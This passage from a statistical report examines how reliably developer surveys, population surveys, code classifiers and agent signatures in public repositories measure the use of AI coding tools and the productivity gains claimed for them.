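The wording of the invitation may also affect who responds. Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026) asked readers whether they were "AI-pilled", curious, wary or "sharpening pitchforks as a neo-Luddite". People with strong views on either side seem more likely to respond to this than those who use a chatbot now and then and don't think about it much. If both enthusiasts and opponents responded in large numbers, the survey might get the overall share of users about right but overestimate daily use and how common strong opinions are.

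Stack Overflow warned that its survey software blocks access from countries including Iran and Syria, and that users in China might have difficulty taking part. SlashData estimates that Greater China has about one in eight of the world's developers. Stack Overflow's published percentages are simple shares of the answers, with no correction for missing countries.

### JetBrains' quotas and adverts

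JetBrains takes more care over its sample. It advertised its January 2026 survey on Instagram and, in China, on the question-and-answer site Zhihu. About 16% of responses came from its own research panel. The adverts and the survey's opening page did not name JetBrains, although the company also promoted the survey on its social media accounts. The invitations described a survey about the tools developers use at work and did not mention AI, to avoid attracting either enthusiasts or sceptics. Leaving out AI is probably the most valuable precaution in any of these opt-in surveys for measuring AI adoption. JetBrains does not report whether it did the same in mid-2026, when it found that 90% of developers used agents weekly.

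JetBrains also set quotas so that each region's share of responses matched its estimated share of the world's developers. It then weighted the answers by region, coding experience and familiarity with JetBrains products. The weighting targets came from its own 2025 survey, which was also opt-in. Any errors in that survey, or in JetBrains' estimates of how many developers each region has, therefore carry over into the January results.

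JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2025* (2025) describes elaborate corrections of this kind. They include 34 checks for suspicious responses, such as a respondent aged 18 to 20 who reported more than 16 years of professional experience. JetBrains used the people who came through general adverts and referrals as its baseline, because they were less likely to be its own customers. It then weighted all 24,534 respondents to match this baseline on employment, programming languages and use of JetBrains products, which involved solving more than 30 equations and inequalities. Since JetBrains users might still have been more willing to finish a survey that took 30 minutes on average, it also cut their share by a tenth, but it does not explain how it chose that figure.

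JetBrains has a commercial interest, because it sells AI tools and promotes them in the articles that report its survey results. The results are not very flattering to it, though. In mid-2026, it reported that 9% of developers used its AI products at work, compared with 39% for Claude Code. Any slant seems more likely to show in its choice of headline than in altered answers. JetBrains benefits if companies believe that nearly all developers use agents, because its editors also run its competitors' agents.

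Self-selection probably makes JetBrains' figures somewhat too high. Even if an invitation doesn't mention AI, people who volunteer half an hour to answer questions about programming tools are likely to be interested in new tools. But this is only a guess about the direction of the bias, because developers who are busy working with agents might have less patience for a questionnaire.

### What weighting cannot repair

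None of the characteristics JetBrains uses to weight its responses measures interest in AI, and an invented example shows how much error that can leave. Suppose that half of all developers are under 35, and that 80% of the younger half and 60% of the older half use AI, so the true figure is 70%. In a survey of these developers, 80% of respondents are under 35, and within each age group AI users are twice as likely to respond as non-users. The survey then finds that 89% of the younger respondents and 75% of the older ones use AI, or 86% overall. Weighting by age lowers the overall figure to 82%, which is still 12 percentage points too high.

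Weighting the two age groups equally corrects the age mix and reduces this to 82%. The result is still 12 points too high because the share of users within each age group is too high in the survey, and weighting by age doesn't change those shares.

Weighting each answer in inverse proportion to the person's chance of responding would remove the bias, but in an opt-in survey nobody knows those chances. Meng shows that his identity still applies after weighting, with a new correlation and an extra factor that grows as the weights become more unequal. Weighting therefore helps only if it reduces the correlation enough to outweigh the error added by unequal weights. It often does, he writes, but it can't be relied on to make a self-selected sample behave like a random one.

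### How strong the bias would have to be

Still, possible bias makes some figures more doubtful than others. A survey that reports 90% use has nine users for every non-user, so if only half of all developers used AI, users would have to be nine times as likely to answer as non-users. For the 68% who use agents daily, a true figure of 50% would require daily users to be only about twice as likely to answer as other developers.

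The table gives the ratio for several possible true figures. A ratio below one means users were less likely than non-users to answer.

| True share | Ratio needed to appear as 90% | Ratio needed to appear as 68% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.0 | 2.1 |
| 60% | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 2.3 | 0.5 |

The vaccine surveys give some idea of how large a bias is realistic. About 60% of American adults had received a first dose by late May 2021. For a survey to show 77%, vaccinated adults would have to be about 2.2 times as likely to answer as unvaccinated adults. If AI users were over-represented to the same degree, a reported 90% would mean a true figure of about 80%, and Stack Overflow's 83% would mean about 69%. The 68% for daily use of agents would fall to 49%.

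A bias of the same strength in the other direction would raise the 90% to 95% and the 68% to 82%. So we can safely conclude that most developers use AI tools, but the surveys can't establish whether the share is nine in ten or eight in ten. The figure for daily use is much less certain, and a bias that could easily exist would change whether it is a majority.

Agreement between the surveys is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all rely on volunteers and may be wrong in the same direction. Recruiting those volunteers in different places reduces this risk somewhat, since a bias due to Stack Overflow's loyal users should not also appear among people who clicked on an Instagram advert. But if people who like new tools are generally more likely to answer surveys about tools, both samples would be biased.

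### Questions that people skip

People also select themselves within a survey by skipping questions or quitting partway through. Stack Overflow's 2026 survey had 103 questions, and 21,115 people answered the one about employer size, 18,876 the one about job satisfaction and only 14,428 the one about their attitude to using AI at work (Stack Overflow, 2026).

The 62% with a favourable attitude were 8,949 of the 14,428 people who answered the question. The survey's other 16,475 respondents gave no answer. The share among all 30,903 respondents would be 29% if none of those 16,475 were favourable and 82% if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely. If half were favourable, the share would be 56%. It would be 62% only if the people who did not answer were favourable at the same rate as those who did.

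Developers who don't use AI seem to have been under-represented among those who answered Stack Overflow's question about how far they trusted the output of AI tools. Of the 14,304 people who answered, only 74 chose "Not sure / I do not use AI tools". About 17% of respondents to the whole survey used no AI, which would be around 2,400 people in a group of that size. Another 1,754 answered that they did not trust AI for most work tasks. Even if all of them were non-users too, non-users would make up only 13% of the group.

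Non-users may have skipped the AI questions, or the survey may not have shown them those questions. In either case, the 62% probably describes AI users more than it describes developers in general. If nearly everyone who answered was a user, 38% of users have no favourable view of AI at work. That would be about three in ten of all respondents, well above the minimum of one in five calculated earlier.

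## Question wording and self-reported gains

Choosing developers at random would remove self-selection, but the results could still mislead if the question changed between years or developers didn't know the answer. Published figures on trust in AI, time saved and productivity all have at least one of these problems.

### Trust in AI output

Between its 2025 and 2026 surveys, Stack Overflow changed the answers that developers could choose from when asked how much they trust AI output. *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported that more developers were using AI tools but that trust in them had fallen. A year later, with the new answer choices, Stack Overflow announced that more than 87% of respondents had "some level of trust" in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year".

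| Answers in 2025 | Share | Answers in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly trust | 3.1% | Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Somewhat trust | 29.6% | Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Not listed, probably neutral | 21.6% | Trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Somewhat distrust | 26.1% | Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
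| Highly distrust | 19.6% | Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| | | Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Answers in the same row of the table are not equivalent. In 2025 people rated how much they trusted the accuracy of AI output, and in 2026 they chose the conditions under which they would trust it.

The four answers about trust that Stack Overflow published for 2025 add up to only 78.4%. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) mentions a neutral option, new in 2025, which probably accounts for the rest. Among people learning to code, the share with moderate or high trust fell from 49% in 2024 to 37% in 2025, but part of that fall may come from people choosing the neutral option when they would previously have picked "somewhat trust".

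The 87% combines all four of the 2026 answers that express trust, whatever condition they attach. A developer who somewhat distrusted AI in 2025 could truthfully choose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing her mind, since people check the work of a source they distrust. If no one's opinion changed, and everyone except those who highly distrusted AI picked one of the four trusting answers in 2026, the share with "some level of trust" would be 80%. The new answer options alone could therefore produce about 49 points of the 56-point increase.

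The group answering also changed. About a fifth of respondents in 2025 did not use AI, but almost no non-users answered the trust question in 2026. In 2025, 33% of everyone who answered chose one of the two trusting answers. Trust among users was therefore at most about 42%, the figure if everyone who chose those answers used AI.

Stack Overflow also misdescribes the most popular answer. It says that 48% trust AI only for "low risk, easily verifiable tasks", but their answer does not mention risk. Another 16% chose a separate answer about low-risk tasks.

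The ends of the two scales are the closest to a fair comparison. The share of respondents choosing the strongest level of trust rose from 3% to 7%, and the share choosing the strongest level of distrust fell from 20% to 12%. Both changes suggest that trust grew, though they would probably be smaller if the 2025 figures left out non-users. Stack Overflow also asked in both years how favourably people viewed using AI in their work, with nearly the same six answers each time. The favourable share rose only from 60% to 62%, although the very favourable share rose from 23% to 32%. Trust and approval are different, but it would be strange for trust almost to triple while approval hardly moved. Developers probably trusted AI somewhat more in 2026, but we can't tell from these figures how much more.

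DORA uses a third kind of scale, from "not at all" through "a little" and "somewhat" to "a great deal". It has no option for distrust, so a sceptic who finds AI-written code occasionally useful would probably tick "a little". If that answer is counted as trust, the same opinions that gave Stack Overflow 33% could produce a high figure.

### Use, hours and productivity

Stack Overflow also broadened its question about AI use in 2026, from the development process to the respondent's whole role at work. A programmer who uses a chatbot only to write emails could answer no to the old version and yes to the new one. The new list of tools to tick may also remind people of tools they would otherwise have forgotten. Both effects would raise the reported share of AI users even if nobody's habits had changed.

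The new definition of a professional developer could raise or lower the figure. For 2026, Our World in Data counts everyone who creates code as a primary part of their job, which includes scientists and analysts who program. This definition may exclude senior engineers who mostly review other people's work, as well as some of the heaviest users of agents, who could reasonably answer that they no longer create much code themselves.

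Stack Overflow's results on what people use AI for are also hard to compare across years. In 2024, 82% used AI for writing code, while the 2025 results list 59% for the same task. The lower figure doesn't show a collapse, because it covers only partial use, and Stack Overflow itself warns that direct comparisons are "tricky".

Other claims are wrong because they attribute a figure to the wrong group. Stack Overflow claimed that 80% of its 2026 respondents used AI for at least an hour a day, but the figure appears to describe only daily users. Daily users were at most 61% of respondents, and 81% of them spent an hour or more, so the share of all respondents who did so was probably no more than half (0.61 × 0.81 = 0.49). For the claim to be true, 96% of all AI users would also have to spend at least an hour on it every day, but only 73% of those with coding assistants or agents used them daily.

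In 2025, Stack Overflow reported that 52% of developers agreed that AI had a positive effect on their productivity, but its survey question was whether AI tools or agents had "changed how you complete development work". The 52% were those who answered yes, either somewhat or to a great extent. A developer who now spent hours repairing AI-written code could also have answered yes. In the same survey, 45% named the extra time needed to debug such code as a problem they had encountered.

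The company did ask what it called agent users whether they agreed with the statement that agents had made them more productive, and 69% agreed. But 12,823 people responded, while only about 9,850 had said that they used agents, so nearly a quarter of the responses must have come from people who had not reported using them.

### Atlassian's time savings

Atlassian, which sells project software to development teams and an AI coding tool called Rovo Dev, has published the series on time saved with the largest swings. Its *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* reports that 38% of developers saved any time with AI in 2024 and that 99% saved meaningful time every week in 2025. The share saving ten or more hours a week then fell from 68% in 2025 to 26% in 2026, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). These figures would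 mean that AI went from helping a minority of developers to saving most of them a quarter of their week, and that most of this gain disappeared a year later.

| Year | Respondents | Recruitment | What people rated or estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over 2,100 developers and managers | With DX and Wakefield Research | How much AI tools improved productivity |
| 2025 | 3,500 in six countries, half of them managers | Wakefield Research, by email invitation | Hours saved each week, in five bands |
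| 2026 | Over 1,100 professionals and about 400 leaders | Not given in Inside IT's account | Includes a figure for ten or more hours saved each week |

The 2024 survey did not measure time saved. Atlassian (2024) ran it with Wakefield Research and DX, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity. DX's *Developers lose a full day per week due to inefficiencies* reports that the survey included over 900 developers, so more than half of the 2,100 respondents were probably managers.

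Atlassian's *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025) gives the full answers. When asked how helpful AI tools were in improving productivity, 30% of respondents answered "not at all", 32% "slightly", 22% "moderately", 11% "very" and 5% "extremely". The last three add up to 38%, so the 38% who supposedly reported "any time saving at all" are the people who found AI at least moderately helpful. Another 32% found it slightly helpful, so on a plain reading, 70% reported some benefit.

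The 2025 survey asked how many hours developers saved each week. 1% chose less than four hours, 31% chose 4–10, 46% chose 11–20, 19% chose 21–30 and 3% chose more than 30. The 99% that Atlassian (2025) describes as saving time are those who chose four hours or more. The published bands don't include a separate answer for zero, so a developer who saved three hours and one who saved none would both be in the remaining 1%. The rise from 38% to 99% isn't a trend, because it compares "at least moderately helpful" with "at least four hours".

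News reports can add errors. ShiftMag's *The Number One Productivity Killer for Devs?* describes the 68% as "up sharply from 46% the prior year". The 2024 results contain no such figure because they report ratings of helpfulness, not hours. The 46% may come from the 2025 results, where it is the share who chose 11–20 hours.

Atlassian gives a margin of error of 1.66 percentage points for its 2025 sample. That figure would be correct for 3,500 people drawn at random, but the respondents were volunteers. It also does not measure whether developers can estimate their time savings to within ten hours. The average saving is about 15 hours a week if each answer is counted as the midpoint of its band. Unsure respondents may also have chosen the middle band, 11–20 hours, because they took it as the normal answer.

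The fall to 26% is harder to dismiss, because both years' figures at least concern hours. Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026), a Swiss news report that puts the figure at 25%, does not give the answer options for 2026. The drop is far too large to be due to chance. Extra work reviewing AI-generated code, which 65% of developers reported, could explain some of it. Yet 87% still agreed that AI helped them write and deliver code faster, and the tools improved over the year. A different mix of countries, another recruitment method or narrower answer bands could each have changed the result substantially. It seems more likely that the 2025 figure was too high than that two-thirds of the benefit disappeared, but the published details are not enough to be sure.

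Inside IT also reports that 72% agreed software development had more friction than before AI, while InfoQ reports that only 28% noticed clearly less. The two figures add up to 100%, so the 72% may include everyone who saw no change.

In March 2026, Atlassian asked its own staff a plainer question about how much time they saved each week "thanks to AI code assistants". More than 6,200 developers answered, nearly all of them users of Rovo Dev. Among those users, the median saving was four to six hours, and the 80th percentile was six to eight. These estimates are far below those of the 2025 survey, but the question covered only coding assistants, not every use of AI. The respondents also work for the company that sells Rovo Dev. Atlassian noted that self-reports can overstate the effect and based its own estimate on the 20th percentile, which was two to four hours.

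### Speed and value

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, separated two meanings of "productivity". Speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. Value is how much more a person's work is worth to them, their team or their managers.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about their gains from AI tools. Only 87 were software engineers. The others included 129 academics and PhD students, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR recruited mainly through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, and METR suspects that they had thought more about the subject or held unusual views on it. It paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each. Participants had programmed for 12 years on average, and half regularly used Claude Code.

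The median respondent reported a speed gain of 3x. For value, METR asked three questions, whose medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x:

- how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement
- what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI

The first and third questions should give matching answers, because someone who would need two months without AI to do what takes one month with it would produce half the value in a month without it. METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the answers, a sign that people find these questions hard.

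The speed gain exceeds the value gain when AI changes which tasks people take on. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Suppose she spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on the website and 36 hours on her usual work, which AI doesn't speed up. Without AI, the same week's tasks would have taken 36 + 4 × 30 = 156 hours, so her speed gain is 3.9x. But without AI she would have skipped the website and spent those 4 hours on her usual work. If the website is worth as much as 4 hours of that work, the value she produces hasn't changed. If it is worth twice as much, her value gain is only 44/40, or 1.1x.

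The speed figure also depends on which tasks are counted. Her gain is 1x on the tasks she would have done anyway and 3.9x on the tasks she actually did. A respondent asked "how much faster are you?" could have either set in mind. METR thinks many people have the second in mind, which inflates their answers. Speed can also miss much of the benefit when AI makes possible a valuable project that nobody would have attempted without it. METR had expected a wider gap between speed and value than it found.

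An employer deciding whether to keep paying for a tool should care more about value, but METR acknowledges that value is the harder of the two to estimate.

Self-reported gains from early 2026 differ widely between METR's results and Atlassian's staff survey. Atlassian's figure of 5 hours saved in a 40-hour week means that a developer does work that would have taken 45 hours without AI, a speed gain of about 1.1x. METR's figure of 3x means that the same week's work would have taken 120 hours, a saving of 80. METR's respondents did different work and perhaps used AI more intensively, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. People who would readily report being three times as fast might hesitate to report that AI saves them 80 hours a week.

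METR had several reasons to doubt the larger answers. It examined the seven people who gave at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could check public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others and had too little information to judge another two. For the seventh, agents did seem to be doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in speed or volume than in value. METR's own employees reported the smallest value gains of any group. They may do different work, or they may have lowered their answers because they knew of METR's earlier trial, in which developers overestimated by about 40 percentage points how much time AI saved them.

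Respondents also estimated their value gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027. Because the wording was the same for all three dates, this comparison avoids the problem in Atlassian's series. But it relies on respondents remembering how useful AI was a year earlier, and many of them had started using agents since then.

### Why people misjudge the time they save

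To estimate how much time AI saved, developers have to imagine how long the same work would have taken without it. The part AI speeds up most is easy to notice. A function that appears in ten seconds can feel like an hour saved. The time spent writing instructions, waiting, reading the result and correcting it is scattered through the day and is easier to forget.

Some of the extra work also falls on the colleagues who review the code, so a developer can truthfully report saving time when the team as a whole saves none. According to InfoQ, engineering leaders in Atlassian's 2026 survey reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did.

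Respondents may also feel pressure to report large time savings. Inside IT reports that 60% of the employees surveyed said their employer treated AI use as an indicator of productivity. These employees might be reluctant to say that the tools save no time, even in an anonymous survey.

### What developers can report

Developers can report their own recent behaviour fairly well. DORA asks people to estimate how many hours they spent interacting with AI on their most recent day at work. Their answers may be off by an hour or so, but they are recalling something that happened. DORA also asks how AI has affected their ability to write code, on a scale from "extremely improved" to "extremely worsened". To answer that, they have to compare their ability with what it would have been without AI, which they did not observe.

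| Question | What the respondent needs to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Did you use AI on your last working day? | A recent event | People differ on what counts as AI |
| How often do you use it? | Their own habits | Words such as "regularly" are vague |
| What do you pay for it? | A bill | The employer may pay |
| How disappointed would you be to lose it? | How they feel about the tool now | They may adapt to the loss better than they expect |
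| How much do you trust it? | Their opinion | The result depends on the answers offered |
| How many hours does it save you? | How long the work would have taken without it | They never saw that happen |
| How much more value do you produce? | What they would have done instead, and its worth | They never saw that either |

The question about disappointment is also hypothetical, but people can report a feeling about a tool they use every day more easily than a quantity. Their answers become much less reliable when they have to name a price. The median respondent in METR's survey would have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which suggests many would miss them badly. But METR had to estimate the salaries with an AI model, and some people offered more than their entire estimated pay. Employees are also poor judges of a work tool's monetary value, because most of the benefit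 goes to their employer.

METR regards this evidence as weak and suggests ways to improve it. Researchers could take the tools away from some randomly chosen respondents for a month, so that respondents would have a reason not to exaggerate. They could also ask employers what they would accept to give up the tools, and ask managers, who may judge their staff's gains less generously than the staff do. METR also wants to survey the same people repeatedly, to find out in March 2027 whether those who predicted a 2.5x gain believe they got it.

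## Random-sample surveys, usage logs and traces in code

Some evidence on AI use comes from sources other than opt-in developer surveys. Economists ask workers of all kinds about AI and then pick out the programmers, statistical offices ask businesses, and researchers look for traces of AI in code. This evidence supports the opt-in surveys' finding that a large majority of developers use AI, but it suggests the share is closer to eight in ten than nine in ten. It is much less informative about daily use.

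### Surveys of the whole workforce

The most useful figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, in which economists have asked working-age Americans about their jobs since 2020. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) pooled four waves between August 2025 and May 2026 and found that 78.8% of software developers and 81.2% of computer programmers, which are separate occupations in US statistics, used generative AI for work. The question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", set no minimum frequency.

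This is not a true random sample, because the survey company Qualtrics invited members of its online panel of about 15 million people, who earn at most a few dollars per survey. Qualtrics aimed for a national mix of traits such as age, income and region, and Bick and colleagues then weighted the answers to match official figures, including those for broad occupations. The questions are mainly about work and pay, so interest in AI should have less effect on who answers than it does in a developer survey. People who join online panels may be unusually fond of technology, but that probably matters less for developers, nearly all of whom are at ease online.

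Bick and colleagues also checked their results against outside figures. The survey matches government data on hours worked, job tenure and working from home, none of which Qualtrics targeted. Its estimate of ChatGPT use is close to one from a survey that drew home addresses at random. Among graduates, however, the survey most over-represented people with degrees in computing, mathematics or statistics.

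Each wave had about 5,000 respondents, and the pooled sample had 13,920 workers with a usable occupation. Software developers make up 1% to 1.5% of American workers, so the sample probably included only 140 to 210 of them. Even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 73% to 85%.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives quarterly figures for all computer and mathematical occupations, a group that includes support staff and statisticians as well as developers. The share using generative AI at work was 54% in August 2024, 71% a year later and 78% in May 2026. Each wave has perhaps 150 people in this group, so the latest rise, from 72% in February, could be chance, but the 23-point rise since August 2024 is too large to be.

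These figures may be slightly low. The survey gives ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney as examples of generative AI, so a developer who only accepts suggestions from a code editor might not count that as using it. Bick and colleagues treat their estimates as a lower bound for this reason.

Two other surveys use panels that pollsters recruited at random, so their samples are better, but they give less detail on developers. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) covers 1,106 employed Americans, surveyed in July 2026 through a panel that the polling firm Ipsos recruits by post from random addresses. Of those whose work included designing computer systems or software, 57% used AI for that task, the highest share for any of the survey's ten tasks. In 10% of cases, AI did all or nearly all of it. If about 100 respondents did such work, the margin of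 error would be around ten points.

Epoch AI's 57% is consistent with the 79% found by Bick and colleagues because it covers a single task. A developer who uses a chatbot to read documentation but designs systems unaided would count as a user in the survey by Bick and colleagues but not in Epoch AI's figure. When Bick and colleagues asked about individual tasks, 59.5% of people who design integrated computer systems said they used AI for that work, as did 54.6% of those who design websites or web applications. Both results are close to Epoch AI's 57%, which is reassuring because one survey used a paid online panel and the other a randomly recruited one.

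Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports how often people use AI. In August 2026, 44% of employees in the technology industry used it daily, compared with 16% of all US employees. The 44% describes an industry rather than an occupation, so it includes salespeople and accountants at software companies and leaves out developers who work for banks or hospitals.

### Recruiting programmers from paid panels

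For *Adoption and uses of LLMs among U.S. tech workers*, the think tank Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,963 people between January and March 2025. It recruited them through Prolific and Connect, two websites that pay people to take part in research, and selected members who reported programming or related technical skills. Of these, 53%, or roughly 1,040 people, worked in IT or computer science. That is several times the number of developers in the national survey, but the sample was less carefully balanced.

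The think tank Rethink Priorities found that 91% of respondents had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for work. This is higher than the 79% among software developers a year later, probably mainly because the think tank asked whether respondents had *ever* done so, a wording it calls lenient. Half used these models for two hours a week or less, and another 11% did not generally use them for work.

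The figure for daily use is less clear. Rethink Priorities puts it at 29%, but also describes four groups of similar size: several times a day, about daily, several times a week, and occasionally. If those groups split the remaining 89% equally, daily use would be about 45%, close to the 47% in Stack Overflow's survey a few months later.

The two surveys also produced similar figures for writing code. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 51% of respondents who used language models for work used them for coding, which is about 46% of the whole sample. The comparable figure from Stack Overflow's 2025 results was 47%. Both samples include many people who are not software developers, so the figures may be close partly by chance.

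### Denmark's population registers

The survey nearest to a proper random sample of developers comes from Denmark. Statistics Denmark has registers of each worker's occupation and employer, and every Dane has a digital mailbox for official post. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, used both to survey workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could strongly affect, including software developers. They chose workplaces at random within each occupation and invited the relevant staff.

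In the latest round, in late 2024, they invited 115,000 people and sent three reminders. About 25,000, or around 22%, gave complete answers. They aimed to invite at least 10,450 people from each occupation that was large enough, so roughly 2,300 developers would have answered if developers responded at the average rate.

A response rate of 22% leaves a lot of room for self-selection, but Humlum and Vestergaard could test for it. The registers hold the age, earnings and wealth of everyone invited, including those who never replied. They also randomly varied the incentive to take part. A better incentive brings in people who would not otherwise have responded, so if their answers resemble everyone else's, willingness to answer probably has little to do with AI use. Humlum and Vestergaard found that their results held up on this test, which is a rough check on the correlation in Meng's formula.

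Their main results on use pool all 11 occupations, from developers to teachers and office clerks. About 60% of respondents had used an AI chatbot at work at least once. Among otherwise similar workers, the share depended heavily on the employer:

| What the employer did | Had ever used a chatbot at work | Used one daily |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 7% |
| Encouraged use | 76% | 18% |
| Encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and gave training | 93% | 28% |

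Even with the most supportive employers, fewer than a third of those who had used a chatbot did so daily. The difference between employers also suggests that a developer survey would overstate adoption if it sampled too many people from companies that promote AI, even if respondents were no keener than their colleagues. However, the Danish figures are two years old and concern chatbots, so they largely predate coding agents.

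### The Census Bureau's business survey

The lowest official figures come from the US Census Bureau, which asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. According to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8% of all businesses had done so in the period ending 3 May 2026, and 39.7% of those in the information sector, which includes software publishers along with broadcasters, film studios and telephone companies.

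*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey sample of about 1.2 million businesses, divided into six groups that take turns to answer. Around 10% of the sample, or some 117,000 businesses, responded between November 2025 and February 2026. One person answers for the whole firm, not as a developer, and a manager may not know what the programmers have installed.

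Counting firms also gives a very different result from counting people. If nine firms with five employees each use no AI and a tenth firm with 955 employees uses it, then 10% of firms use AI, but 95.5% of workers are at a firm that uses it. A Federal Reserve staff note (2026) compares the Census figures with other surveys. According to a summary of the note by TechInformed, a technology news site, about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

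Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked businesses about AI used "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any business function". A firm whose developers used AI only on its internal payroll program could have answered no before the change and yes after it. Bonney and colleagues found that 41% of the businesses using AI used it in IT, which comes to about 7% of all businesses. Since most businesses employ no programmers, that 7% is compatible with almost any rate of AI use among developers.

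### Detecting AI-written code

Researchers can avoid asking anyone by examining the code that developers publish. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to tell whether a person or an AI had written a function, a self-contained block of code that performs one job. They worked only with Python, a widely used programming language, and proceeded as follows:

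1. They collected about 4,000 functions that people had written. Many came from GitHub in 2018, before AI could write useful code, and the rest from later collections of hand-written test problems.
2. They had one language model describe in English what each function did, including its inputs and outputs.
3. They gave only the description to a second model, which wrote a new function from it. Each human function now had an AI-written twin that did the same job.
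4. They trained a classifier on 80% of these examples. It builds on GraphCodeBERT, a model that represents a function's text, comments and flow of data as a list of numbers, and it estimates the probability that AI wrote the function.
5. They tested the classifier on the remaining 20% and then ran it on 31 million functions from GitHub, keeping only those in which a developer had changed more than 80% of the lines.

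Using separate models to write the description and the code was meant to keep details of the original function out of the generated version. Otherwise, the classifier would have had to tell apart nearly identical functions.

On the test examples the classifier scored 0.964 on a standard measure of accuracy. This means that if it received one AI-written and one human-written function at random, it would give the AI-written one the higher probability about 96% of the time. It still makes mistakes on individual functions, so Daniotti and colleagues corrected the total:

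share written by AI = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The classifier's true positive rate is the share of AI-written functions it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human-written functions it flags. If these rates were a hypothetical 85% and 10%, and the classifier flagged 32.5% of the functions in a sample, the AI-written share would be (0.325 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10), or 30%.

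The correction works only if the error rates on the test examples also apply to real code from 2024. If programmers had picked up habits from AI and the false positive rate had risen to 15%, the same sample would be 25% AI-written. The correction could also understate AI use, because the training examples came from three OpenAI models and the classifier may miss code from other companies' models or code that a developer has rewritten. If the true positive rate were 70%, the AI-written share would be 37.5%.

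Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of Python functions by contributors in the United States at the end of 2024. The figures were 24.3% for Germany, 23.2% for France, 21.6% for India, 15.4% for Russia and 11.7% for China. Within the United States, the share was 41% for people who had just joined GitHub and 28% for the most experienced users. The American estimate rose sharply just after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which is good evidence that the classifier detects AI-written code and not a gradual change in style.

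The figures for the other countries come from samples of 2,000 programmers a year, and locations come from what users put in their profiles. China's figure may be off because many developers there use a rival site, Gitee. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Science*, gives a slightly lower US estimate of 29%, from over 30 million contributions by 160,097 developers. The researchers' institute, the Complexity Science Hub, announced it under the title *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, which omits that the estimate covers only Python functions in public projects.

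Daniotti and colleagues measured how many functions AI wrote, which the opt-in surveys barely address, rather than how many developers used it. If users and non-users wrote the same number of functions each, the 29% could mean that 62% of developers used AI, as in Stack Overflow's 2024 survey, for just under half of their functions, or that a third of developers used it for nearly all of theirs.

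### Signatures of coding agents

Some coding agents sign their work, so researchers can identify it without a classifier. The signature appears in a commit (a saved set of changes to a project) or a pull request (a proposal to merge such changes into the main version). METR (2026) mentioned in February that Claude Code had written about 4% of all commits on GitHub.

Later counts are much higher, but they measure pull requests, so they are not directly comparable. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), from a group that runs a public index of coding agents, reports that 22% of public pull requests in July 2026 carried an agent's mark. The share ranged from 9% for the programming language Ruby to 38% for Swift, which developers use mostly for Apple devices. Claude Code's marked pull requests rose from 18,800 a week in December 2025 to 514,000 in August 2026. The Claude Code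 count is an estimate based on searching for a standard phrase in the text, while the counts for some other agents are exact.

Amplifying treats its counts as minimums, because agents leave many contributions unsigned:

- Code that a developer writes with AI inside an editor usually appears under the developer's own name.
- OpenAI's Codex signs nothing when it runs on a developer's own computer, so Amplifying counts only its cloud service.
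- Developers often combine several commits into one before merging, which can erase the signature.
- Private projects, where most paid programming takes place, are invisible.

Traces in public code can greatly understate use. GitHub Copilot has 4.7 million paying users, but its agent opened fewer than 14,000 public pull requests in the latest week. Changes in signing can also look like changes in use. Cursor, an AI-based code editor, signed almost nothing before February 2026 and then about a million commits a month through the spring, although its users had not suddenly begun to rely on it.

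The marks can also exaggerate agent use. An agent's signature may appear on a change that a developer largely wrote herself, and one enthusiast running several agents can open more pull requests than a whole team. Public GitHub also has many students and hobbyists. So the 22% is good evidence that agents now do a substantial part of public programming, but it doesn't measure the share of professional developers who use them.

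### What a logged "active user" proves

The companies that supply AI tools have the most complete records of how people use them, and these logs avoid the errors that arise when people forget or exaggerate their use. But a supplier sees only its own customers, so it cannot work out what share of all developers use AI.

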